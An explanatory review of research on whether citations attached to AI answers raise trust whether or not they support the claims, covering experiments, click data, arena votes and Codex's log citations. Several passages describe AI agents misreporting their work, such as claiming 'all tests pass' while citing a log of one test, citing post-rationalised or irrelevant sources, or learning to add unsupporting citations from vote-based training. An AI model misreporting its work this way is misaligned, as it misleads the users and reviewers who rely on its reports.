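# Do attached citations raise trust in AI claims whether or not they are valid?

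## What does it mean for a citation to raise trust regardless of its validity?

AI search tools and chatbots commonly attach citations to their answers, and some AI coding agents do much the same when they report on finished work. A citation is a pointer, usually a web link, attached to a claim to show where readers can find support for it. People may believe a claim more when it has a citation. This might happen only when the citation leads to real support, or whenever a citation is present.

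*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a true answer with a useless source. Someone asks a search tool for the capital of Germany, and it correctly answers Berlin but links to a page about the city's nightlife. Now suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent replies that the bug is gone and all tests pass, and it links "all tests pass" to a terminal log, the text that a command printed when it ran. The log is real, but it shows a passing result for only one of the project's two hundred tests. A reader who opens neither link sees only that both claims have sources.

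### Codex and the log citation

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. In the usual version, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes, the user sends a request, and the model reasons about it, calls a tool (to read a file or run a command, for example), takes in the result and repeats these steps until it produces a final response. That final response is the completion report, the agent's account of what it did and whether the task is done. The trace is the step-by-step record of actions and results that the user can see. A log citation links a claim in the agent's report to a recorded command, tool output, test result or file.

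An OpenAI glossary defines an agent as the worker that "reasons over context, uses tools, and completes a task". This is a little generous, because an agent may not complete the task, and the user needs to find out whether it did. An agent makes a false completion claim if it reports that it did work it did not do, or that its work functions when it does not.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is the clearest example of log citation. OpenAI (2025) described it that May in an addendum to a system card, a developer's report on how a model works and what risks it carries. Each task ran in its own sealed cloud environment with a copy of the user's code, where Codex could edit files and run tests. OpenAI trained Codex to provide "verifiable evidence of its actions through citations of terminal logs and files", so that users could validate the work.

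OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Codex* (2025), reproduces Codex's standing instructions for citations. If Codex has browsed files or used the terminal, it must add citations to its final response where relevant. A file citation gives a path and line numbers, and a terminal citation identifies a chunk of output and the lines within it. The line numbers must be correct, the lines must not be blank, and the cited material must be "directly relevant to the word or clause before the citation". When Codex proposes changes for other programmers to review, file citations belong in the summary and terminal citations in the section on testing. A screenshot in the post shows a summary of a bug fix and a terminal panel with a single passing test. The panel is good evidence that this test passed, but it would be a poor citation for a claim that the whole test suite passed.

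In its launch post, OpenAI tells users that they must still check all agent-generated code by hand before using it, so the citations are not meant to replace review. The word "verifiable" is accurate because a log citation makes a check possible, but someone still has to do it.

It is hard to establish whether the practice continues in 2026. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) still promised citations, terminal logs and test results with each task. Later guidance is looser. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt for the command-line version of the agent that includes instructions for clickable file references but no format for citing terminal output. If the user wants to see a command's output, the agent is to relay the important details or summarise the key lines. A summary of a log is another claim by the agent, so it does not count as a log citation.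 OpenAI's *Codex Manual* leaves it to users to ask for evidence, and gives a sample prompt that has Codex run checks and report the commands and results.

Two OpenAI pages from late 2026, *Using GPT-6.2* and *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, do not mention log citations. Neither is meant to describe what a finished task looks like, so the omission proves little. VeitB (2026) also announced a new version of the cloud product on OpenAI's developer forum on September 30, in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*. We can safely say that Codex cited its logs in 2025, but whether the current cloud product does is unconfirmed.

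Many users will read the completion report first and perhaps read nothing else. According to the *Codex* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, users of the command-line version see summaries of the agent's reasoning and actions, and can switch to a transcript mode for more detail. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guide suggests that developers instruct the model to treat its final answer as the user's first look at the work, because the interface collapses the earlier updates once that answer appears.

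### How a citation can fail

A citation is valid if its source exists, can be opened, and supports the claim it accompanies. Invalid citations look different in a search answer than in an agent's report.

| Failure | In a search answer | In an agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | A paper that nobody ever wrote | Output from a command that the agent never ran |
| Broken | A link that opens an error page | A line number past the end of the log |
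| Irrelevant | A nightlife page for "Berlin is the capital" | A code-formatting log for "all tests pass" |
| Real and on topic, but not supporting | An article on how Bonn lost its status as capital, with no mention of Berlin | A log of one passing test for "all tests pass" |

Wallat and colleagues consider invented sources relatively easy to spot, which is surely right for a reader who clicks the citation. A source that is real and on topic takes more work to check, because the reader has to open it, find the passage and compare it with the claim.

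They also describe a subtler fault, in which each citation is harmless on its own but attached to the wrong words. When a user asked how long a character called Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*, a system answered that in the novel she is in a coma for three months. It attached two citations to the word "novel" and three to the title, but none to "three months", the actual answer. A hurried reader could easily assume that one of the five supports it.

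A language model may cite an irrelevant document because it already has the answer from its training and then picks a retrieved document to cite by matching words. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and tested for it with Command-R+, a model built to answer from documents and cite them. They first collected the model's cited answers to real user questions. They then took a short phrase the model had supported with a citation, such as "Carl Weathers" in an answer about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. In one run, the other document was an article on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited it for the casting of *Rocky*.

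In the 936 cases where the model repeated its original phrase, it cited such a random document 116 times, or 12 per cent. The figure was 57 per cent when the researchers pasted the phrase onto documents that the model had judged relevant but never cited. Because these results come from tampered documents and one model, they don't measure how often citations are bad in ordinary use. They do show one way a page can be cited merely because it contains the right words.

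Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct but unfaithful when the document supports the claim but played no part in producing it. Such a citation is valid under the definition above, because a reader who opens it finds support for the claim. Validity does not guarantee truth either. A page that contains a false statement is a valid citation for an answer that repeats it. A claim can also be true when its citation is invalid, as with the nightlife page.

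A log can be authentic, meaning genuine and unaltered, without supporting the particular claim it is cited for. The log with one passing test is authentic, but it does not establish that two hundred tests pass. A log can also fail to support a claim because it is out of date. Where a project specified checks, the 2025 instructions to Codex required it to confirm that they passed after all code changes had been made, with the word "after" in capitals, because a log from before the last edit is a true record of code that no longer exists. A product that guarantees the authenticity of its logs therefore rules out invented citations but not these other failures. How often agents' reports mislead in this way is a separate, empirical question.

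### Trust, reliance, overreliance and scrutiny

Trust, reliance, overreliance and scrutiny are easy to confuse. Trust is a person's stated belief that a claim or system is accurate, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a claim or acting on it. Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong. Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into checking, which researchers can measure by sources opened, time spent or errors found.

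A change in people's ratings does not by itself show that their behavior has changed. A programmer with a deadline may merge code she would rate four out of ten, while a colleague who rates the agent nine may still read every line because the company requires it.

More reliance also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If a reader sees 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and accepts 60 per cent of them without being able to tell right from wrong, she accepts 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones. If citations raise her acceptance to 80 per cent for right and wrong answers alike, she accepts 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Her overreliance has gone up, but 18 of the 20 additional answers she accepts are right. Whether she is better off depends on how much a wrong answer harms her, which a trust rating can't measure.

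Measures of scrutiny can disagree. A reviewer who opens every log but misses the error would score high on effort and zero on errors found. Less checking may also do no harm when the claims are true. For an agent's report, the pressing question is whether citing a log makes a reviewer less likely to catch a false claim that the task was completed. An experiment in which people rate search answers provides only indirect evidence on this.

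### The weak and the strong version

The thesis that citations raise trust whether or not they are valid can mean two things, which are easiest to tell apart in symbols. Let N be mean trust in a claim with no citation, V mean trust in the same claim with a valid citation, and I mean trust in it with an invalid one. The presence effect is the change in trust from attaching a citation, which is V − N for valid citations and I − N for invalid ones. The validity effect is V − I. The claim must be the same throughout, since otherwise readers might trust a plausible claim with an invalid citation more than an implausible one with a valid citation for reasons unrelated to the citations.

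The weak version is that invalid citations raise trust above its level with no citation, so I − N is greater than zero. The strong version adds that they raise it as much as valid citations do, so V − I is zero or too small to matter. It needs both conditions because V and I would also be equal if readers ignored citations altogether, in which case citations would not raise trust.

Here are four invented mean ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one claim.

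| What readers see beside the claim | Mean trust | Presence effect | Validity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | 50 | | |
| Valid citation | 70 | +20 | |
| Link to an irrelevant page | 62 | +12 | 8 |
| Broken link | 49 | −1 | 21 |

The irrelevant link gains 12 points over no link, which supports the weak version for irrelevant pages, but a valid link gains 20, which counts against the strong version. If the irrelevant page had scored 70, both versions would hold for it. Neither version holds for broken links, so an experiment that tested only the irrelevant page could not justify the general claim that "invalid citations raise trust." Comparing only the first two rows would show a large presence effect but would not test either version.

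Sampling error is a bigger problem for the strong version. A small experiment may well miss a difference of 8 points, so failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. To support the strong version, researchers need an estimate precise enough to rule out any validity effect that would matter.

"Regardless" is also ambiguous. It could mean that readers trust a claim even when they know its citation is bad, or that they don't notice the citation is bad. Suppose one reader in ten opens the irrelevant link, sees the problem and drops to a rating of 30, while the other nine never look and stay at 70. The mean is 66, only 4 points below the valid citation, so the result comes close to the strong version. Yet no reader saw that the source was bad and trusted the claim anyway. A small validity effect is therefore compatible with readers who care a good deal about validity but seldom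 find out whether a citation is valid.

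## Do wrong citations raise trust in controlled experiments?

Most of the evidence comes from two online experiments that began a week apart in March 2024. In one, people put their own questions to a chatbot, and some of them got citations picked at random. In the other, everyone read the same nine answers, but the researchers had tampered with some of the links. The data are less clear than the two papers' abstracts, which both report that citations raise trust even when they are wrong.

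### Random citations on a chatbot's answers

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 participants each asked ten questions of their choice. The site sent each question to GPT-4 and cut the answer to three sentences. Participants then rated their trust in the answer on a slider from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five. Each citation was a small numeral that revealed a web address when the mouse passed over it.

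To make a "valid" citation, the researchers ran a Google search on the finished answer and attached the top one or five results. For a random citation, they used links from searches for earlier participants' questions. They did not check that the "valid" pages supported the answers, so some were probably on topic but did not support them. If so, comparing the two kinds of citation understates how much validity affects trust.

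Mean trust was 7.73 with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both gains over no citation were statistically significant but modest, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings). The difference between one and five citations was not significant. Answers to factual questions were rated 0.37 points higher than answers to other questions, about the same as the gain from adding one citation. The cited answers also took slightly longer to appear, because the site had to run the search first, so the citation was not the only difference.

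These averages mix valid and random citations. To separate them, Ding and colleagues fitted a regression that also allowed for age, education, politics and other traits. Having a citation added 0.394 points, and having a random one took away 0.268. In the notation of the previous section, V − N is 0.394 and I − V is −0.268, so

I − N = 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126.

A random citation would therefore raise trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citation, about a third of the gain from a valid one.

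Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that trust rose even with random citations, but they do not report a test of this sum. Their regression tests only whether each coefficient differs from zero. The closest test to a direct one covers only the answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citation, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings gives the 0.13 gain a 95 per cent interval of about −0.08 to 0.34, so the data are compatible with no gain.

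The estimated 0.13-point gain from random citations is also hard to reconcile with the raw averages. About 44 per cent of the people who saw citations saw random ones, so the two coefficients imply an average gain of 0.28 points for cited answers, but the raw means differ by 0.41. Combining the raw means with the 0.268 gap between valid and random citations gives a gain of about 0.26 from a random citation. The adjustment for personal traits may explain the discrepancy, or the researchers may have coded the random-citation variable unexpectedly, but the published tables aren't enough to tell. The ratings are public, so anyone could compare the random and no-citation groups directly.

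### Three thousand ratings from three hundred people

A more serious problem is that Ding and colleagues analysed 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person, when each participant gave ten. Some people give high scores to nearly everything. If a few more of them land in the cited group by chance, that group will look more trusting, and treating their ratings as independent will make the difference look like solid evidence. The regression command the researchers published makes no allowance for this.

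The usual correction multiplies the variance of an estimate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between two ratings from the same person. If ρ is 0.3 and each person gives ten ratings, the factor is 3.7, so the 3,040 ratings carry about as much information as 820 independent ones, and the standard errors nearly double. The 0.394 gain from a citation would still be significant, but the 0.268 penalty for a random one would not.

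Ding and colleagues do not report ρ. By the same formula, the penalty is no longer significant if ρ is above about 0.16, and the gain is no longer significant if ρ is above about 0.44. People use ten-point scales quite differently, so a value above 0.16 would not be surprising. The evidence is therefore stronger for the presence effect than for the validity effect.

### What checking meant, and who checked

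The researchers counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over its numeral, which displayed the address. By this generous standard, people checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or 9.77 per cent. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once. Checking was more common with five citations (59 of 101 people) than with one (24 of 96), though five numerals are also easier to hover over by accident.

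A random citation looks exactly like a valid one until someone hovers over it. No one hovered over the citations in about nine answers in ten, so their validity could not have directly affected those ratings. If the whole 0.268 penalty came from the remaining tenth, trust in those answers would have to fall by about 2.7 points, to around 5.5. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55.

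People might instead have seen one odd address and become suspicious of everything afterwards. Ding and colleagues expected this, and compared each checker's ratings for the three questions before a check with their ratings for the three after it. Trust did not fall significantly, even when the citation was random. Chance is therefore a likely source of much of the penalty. For most participants, the experiment compared seeing a numeral with seeing none, and they had very little way to know whether the numeral led anywhere useful.

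Participants who checked gave lower ratings, but this is only a correlation, because they chose when to check. A doubtful answer may have prompted them to check, or seeing an odd address may have lowered their rating. Some people may also be more sceptical in general, and so both check more and rate lower. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that low trust leads to checking, which fits a theory that treats trust as the absence of monitoring. They would have needed to randomly assign which participants hovered to find out how checking affects trust.

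### Identical answers with altered links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, avoided the problem of differing questions by showing everyone the same text. They collected real Google AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, for nine queries. Five queries were about disputed policies, such as whether more gun control increases or reduces crime, and the others included one about how often adults need vaccines. The 4,927 participants resembled US adults in age, gender and ethnicity.

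One group of 814 people read the answers with citations removed, and another group of 785 read them with clickable citations. The remaining groups saw other features, such as highlighting of uncertain passages. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

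Each person in the citation group saw three answers with a bad link, chosen at random from seven of the nine. The researchers made the bad versions by replacing one link in each answer. The new link was broken in five answers and opened an irrelevant page in two. The researchers excluded the queries on inflation and vaccines from this comparison because Google's original answers to them already had faulty citations.

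The estimates below are in points on the seven-point scales, and the 95 per cent intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Citations against none | +0.091 (0.05 to 0.13) | +0.121 (0.06 to 0.18) |
| One bad link against all valid links | −0.021 (−0.05 to 0.01) | −0.008 (−0.06 to 0.04) |
| Broken links only | −0.021 (−0.05 to 0.01) | −0.024 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
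| Irrelevant links only | −0.009 (−0.14 to 0.12) | +0.042 (−0.13 to 0.22) |

Citations raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, about half the gain that Ding and colleagues found. Highlighting uncertain passages had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.157.

The intervals in the top row are too narrow because each person rated nine answers, and the standard errors for comparisons between groups again ignore this. Li and Aral also ran a test that doesn't depend on those standard errors. They reshuffled people among the groups 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one, which gave p-values of 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing. The p-value for trust corresponds to an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.17, so the presence effect is probably real but may be tiny.

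### How large a validity effect could the null result hide?

Li and Aral found no significant difference in trust between answers with one bad link and answers with only valid links. The estimate is fairly precise on the seven-point scale, and its interval rules out a loss of trust much greater than 0.05 points. But citations raised trust by only 0.091 points, so a bad link could still cancel more than half of that gain. The reshuffling test is a little more lenient and does not rule out a loss of about 0.07 points, which is three quarters of the gain.

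The null result for irrelevant links is very weak evidence, because it rests on two queries and the interval is wide enough to include a loss greater than the entire gain from citations. The evidence about broken links is better, even though a broken link is easier to recognise than an irrelevant one once someone clicks it.

The method can detect larger effects. In another group, Li and Aral varied the share of earlier users who had supposedly found an answer helpful, and low figures reduced trust by 0.213 compared with high ones. But everyone could see those figures on the page, whereas participants had to click the bad link, one of several, to discover that it was bad. Even fairly careful readers could have missed it.

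The study also has no group that saw only bad links. The conclusion that hallucinated citations raise trust combines the findings that citations raised trust on average and that making one link bad had no detectable effect. An answer with one bad link and several good ones still has some real support, so a reader who trusts it more than an answer with no links is not obviously making a mistake.

The inflation query is closer to a test of wrong citations. Google's answer on how governments fight inflation included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article on fighting deflation. Everyone in the citation group saw this answer with that source, and citations still raised trust significantly. On the vaccine query, the answer gave a narrower age range for a booster than the page it cited, and citations had no significant effect on trust. Two answers that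 Google happened to get wrong can't settle the question, but on the inflation query, people did trust a wrong answer more when it had citations.

### Differences by topic and education

Citations significantly raised trust on three of the nine queries: inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of police. They had no significant effect on gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. One would expect some nonsignificant results, because each query alone provides much less data. Still, when Li and Aral tested whether the effect on trust varied between queries, they found more variation than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests). They found no such evidence that the effect on willingness to share varied.

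Citations raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, more among people working outside technology than those inside it, and more among Democrats than Republicans. These comparisons pool valid and invalid links, so they don't show that graduates are better at spotting a bad citation. Graduates may just care less whether a claim has a citation at all. Li and Aral write in their discussion that people with less experience of generative AI are more susceptible, but in their results frequency of use made no significant difference.

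### Citations increased effort without exposing the bad links

The citation group spent about six seconds longer on each page, which typically took around 50 seconds, and made 0.33 more clicks per page. On these measures, citations increased scrutiny. If citations worked by discouraging people from checking, one would expect the group to spend less time on each answer.

Both measures are crude. The click count includes the clicks needed to enter ratings, which is why the typical page had eight or nine. If all the extra clicks landed on links, people opened about one link for every three answers. They may have spent the extra seconds reading the sources, or just looking at a fuller page. The difference was greatest at the start and had shrunk after the first three answers, so a study with only one or two questions might overstate how much people look into citations.

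The added effort does not seem to have helped anyone find the bad links. People spent about as long on answers with a bad link as on answers without one. Li and Aral reasoned that people would be most likely to notice a bad link in the first answer, where they clicked most, but a bad link there did not significantly change trust in that answer or in the later ones.

Across the AI-search groups, people who trusted an answer more tended to spend slightly less time on it. But adding citations at random raised both trust and time spent, so the correlation doesn't show that raising trust reduces effort. This is a good reason to be cautious about the similar correlation between checking and trust in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

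### Later experiments

Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated as of late 2026. Several later studies test parts of the thesis, with mixed results.

The largest experiment is by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*. In June 2025, they showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some screenshots had source icons beneath the answer, others had various signs of the chatbot's confidence, and a control group saw neither. Trust was not significantly higher with source icons than in the control group.

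This challenge is weaker than the sample size suggests. Most participants saw signs of confidence, and judging from the published statistics, the two relevant groups had only about 1,040 people combined. A comparison that small would probably miss an effect the size of the one Li and Aral found, and could easily miss the larger one from Ding and colleagues. Participants also could not click the icons, and Warren and colleagues did not vary whether the sources supported the answer, so their experiment tests only the effect of citations being present.

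*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) reports another null result. Sixty-six liberals and conservatives rated screenshots of chatbot answers on divisive political subjects, and citations did not significantly change their trust. Whether the answer agreed with their politics mattered much more. In a user study, Łajewska and Balog (*Trust Me on This*, 2026) found that naming sources strongly raised trust for factual and technical questions, while people largely ignored sources on subjective ones. Li and Aral's topic results fit this pattern only loosely. Citations had no detectable effect for gun control or immigration, as the pattern would predict, but they also had none for vaccines.

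Only one of these later studies, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* by Sohn, Hong and Park, varied whether the citation matched the answer. Its six participants saw quiz questions with a chatbot's answer and a button to view the source. When they opened the source, they accepted 58 per cent of answers with a matching citation and 16 per cent of those with an unrelated one. Across all trials, including those where they didn't open the source, the gap was only a few percentage points.

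That is what one would expect if people care about validity but often don't check it. But the figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that participants accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source they had not opened, but only about 62 per cent of those with a matching source they had not opened, although the two would have looked the same. With six participants and such inconsistent figures, the pilot justifies little more than running a proper experiment.

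In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy to the participants, who felt no need to check the citations. The study had no comparison group, but it suggests that the pattern isn't limited to artificial websites and screenshots.

### The weak version and the strong version

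Ding and colleagues estimated that trust was slightly higher with random citations than with no citation, but lower than with valid ones. This favours the weak version of the thesis, that even wrong citations raise trust, and counts against the strong version, that they raise it as much as valid ones. Both conclusions are tentative, because the first difference was small and untested, and the second may not hold after a correction for repeated ratings.

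Li and Aral provide better evidence for the strong version, but only for answers in which one link is bad and the rest are good. Even for those answers, their results don't rule out a validity effect more than half as large as the presence effect. They also support the weak version for such answers, but they had no group with only bad links, so they leave open whether it holds when every citation is invalid. In both experiments, people could discover a bad citation only by hovering over it or clicking it, so neither shows that readers keep trusting an answer once they know its source is bad.

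## What do users of live AI search do with citations?

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a citation in about one answer in ten. People who use AI search in daily life seem to open its sources much less often, and the best evidence for this comes from browsing records. Votes between competing answers are instead evidence on whether people prefer answers with more citations, and whether they care if those citations support the text.

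### Clicks on cited sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed web browsing that 900 US adults let an app record in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18 per cent of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview on only 1 per cent of visits to pages with one. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without an AI Overview.

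The app recorded the addresses of the pages people visited, not their clicks, so the researchers had to infer the clicks. In April they ran each search again and collected up to three sources from the summary. If the next address a person visited matched one of these sources, they counted a click. The method misses people who opened a fourth source or whose summary in March cited different pages. It can also overcount, because if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, a visit to it counted as a click on the summary. These errors could change the figure a little, but the true rate could be 5 per cent only if the method had missed four clicks in five.

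PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reports that Google rejected the study, saying its method was flawed and its searches were unrepresentative. One month of searches by 900 people could well differ from Google's overall traffic, although Pew used a panel meant to represent US adults.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same data, so its figure of 1 per cent is not a new measurement. It adds a fairer comparison of clicks on ordinary results. Google tends to show summaries for questions and longer queries, which might attract fewer clicks anyway. After adjustment for the form of the query and for differences between people, the odds of clicking on a result were still about half as high when there was a summary. The gap narrowed as queries got longer.

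Experimental evidence points the same way. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes Agarwal and Sen's two-week field experiment with 1,000 users, in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), apparently referring to the same experiment, puts the reduction at 38 per cent and adds that users reported no gain in satisfaction. Clicks on ordinary results matter here because readers can use any relevant page to check an AI answer, even if the answer doesn't cite it.

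But someone who doesn't click wasn't necessarily persuaded by the summary. They may not have read it. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 60 per cent of US adults said they ever read these summaries and 30 per cent said they don't. Others may have already known the answer, cared too little to check, or doubted the summary and checked it elsewhere. In the 2025 data, about two thirds of all searches, with or without a summary, ended with the person either continuing on Google or going to a site that was not in the results. Some of that activity could have been checking.

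Readers also rarely clicked on citations before AI search. Piccardi (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged a month of clicks on references in the English edition. Readers clicked on a reference in about 0.29 per cent of page views (0.56 per cent on desktop and 0.13 per cent on mobile). By this standard, 1 per cent is fairly high, but the two rates are not strictly comparable because an encyclopedia article is usually much longer than an AI Overview (typically 67 words in Pew's data).

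Wikipedia readers clicked on references more often when pages were shorter or lower in quality. Piccardi interprets this to mean that people turn to references when the article lacks the information they want. If people use AI summaries the same way, the click rate partly reflects how complete the answers are, and a low rate could equally mean that readers found what they wanted or that they trusted the answers too readily.

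### Do people who trust AI answers click less?

People who trust AI search answers say they open the sources more often than people who distrust them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if trust took the place of checking. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US). Among those who had seen an AI search answer in the past week, 33 per cent said they always or often click on its links, and 28 per cent said they rarely or never do. The share who said they always or often click was 46 per cent among people who trust AI answers and 20 per cent among people who distrust them.

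The Reuters Institute offers two explanations. People may use links to learn more rather than to check the answer, or those who click may find that the sources match the answers and come to trust them as a result. A third possibility is that some people are keener on AI search, so they both trust it and use more of its features.

This need not conflict with the experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which people who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. The survey asked about general habits, while the experiment recorded ratings of particular answers. A keen user may trust AI answers in general and open many links out of interest, but still be most likely to open one when an answer looks wrong.

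The survey figures are also self-reported. They are hard to reconcile with web-tracking data, although the Reuters Institute describes the two as broadly in line. If a third of users clicked on a link in even one answer out of five, the overall rate would be above 6 per cent, but Pew found 1 per cent. Many respondents probably overstated how often they click. If people who like AI search overstated it more than others, the association between trust and clicking could be partly or wholly an artefact.

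A year later, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) surveyed people in 27 countries. Only 4 per cent said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. But the 4 per cent is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9 per cent of them used chatbots for news. Among those who did, 42 per cent said they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*. The 4 per cent figure therefore doesn't support the conclusion in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* that almost nobody clicks.

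In the 2026 survey, 51 per cent of chatbot users who click links said they wanted more detail. The Decoder reports that 44 per cent wanted to verify facts and 43 per cent wanted to check the source. Both of these reasons were more common among chatbot users than among users of search engines or social media. Still, more than half of those who click did not give verifying facts as a reason. Counting clicks therefore overstates how much people check, because it includes clicks made for other reasons, but it also misses checks that people make elsewhere.

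### Votes between paired answers

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes collected over seven weeks that spring on a public website of the same name. A visitor typed a question and saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems side by side, with links the visitor could open. The visitor could then vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both.

To estimate how citations affect votes, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, which turns the results of many pairwise contests into a strength score for each contestant. They added a term for the number of citations:

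P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + βd)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two systems, and d is the normalised difference in the number of sources their answers cite. If β is positive, the answer with more citations tends to win even when the systems are equally strong. The estimate of β was 0.209, so for two equally strong systems, a one-unit increase in d would raise the chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. The coefficient for answer length was larger, at 0.334.

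Longer answers have more room for citations, so length could explain some of the preference for citations, but probably not all of it. In an earlier analysis of about 7,000 votes, Arena, the organisation that runs the website, put length, citation count and types of source into one model, and both length and citation count remained significant. But neither analysis measures answer quality, and a system that finds better material for a question may both write a better answer and cite more pages.

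Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the topic can't favour one over the other, but it can change how much citations matter. The link between citations and votes was strongest for questions that asked for analysis, and it was not significant for requests for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. The overall estimate therefore depends on what visitors asked. The appearance of the citations mattered little, as answers that Arena randomly switched to a standard citation format did only slightly better (coefficient 0.044).

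To test whether users responded to the validity of citations, Miroyan and colleagues used a separate language model to split the answers in about 780 conversations into claims and classify each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. They then added the number of citations of each kind to their statistical model of users' votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, and contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

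The similarity between the two coefficients supports the strong version of the thesis less than it appears to. Longer answers contain more claims and so more citations of every kind, and the researchers do not say that they adjusted for length in this part of the analysis. If they did not, the general preference for long answers could have produced both coefficients.

The "irrelevant" label also covers some near misses. The examples the researchers looked at included tangentially related sources and claims that went slightly beyond the cited page. Even a reader who opened such a page might not notice the problem. Any supporting citations that the language model wrongly labelled irrelevant would also bring the two coefficients closer together. The researchers left out pages they could not retrieve, so we can conclude little from the result about broken or invented links.

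The paper does not report whether voters opened any sources. Like most participants in the experiments, they may not have known which citations were good. A vote also doesn't measure trust, since someone may believe both answers equally but prefer one because it is clearer or more complete.

In the same paper, the researchers also ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. On a general chat site, where they turned off the search version's citations, the two did about equally well, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without it and 245 ties. On Search Arena, the version without search lost to search systems by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. The citations may not explain this difference, because the opponents on Search Arena included many other models and visitors there asked more questions that needed current information.

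If developers train models on such votes, the models may learn to add citations even when the sources don't support the text. This could happen even if voters were choosing longer answers rather than citations, because training can reinforce any feature common in winning answers. The concern is already practical, since a later conference poster by Miroyan and colleagues names the language model Olmo 3 as an example of training with their data.

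### How often do the citations support the text?

The clearest figures still come from an early audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. Human annotators rated how helpful each answer was, then checked its citations. On average, 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (a measure called citation precision). Citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of sentences, partly because many sentences had none.

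The engines with the most precise citations tended to get lower ratings for usefulness.

| Search engine | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Precision and usefulness had a strong negative correlation (−0.96), but the four pairs of averages in the table produce the same figure, so it is based on only four data points. The average usefulness ratings also differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

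The ratings don't mean that people like bad citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution that the cited pages supported but that didn't help answer the question. YouChat left most of its sentences without support and still got the highest rating, which is hard to square with a simple account in which citations make an answer attractive.

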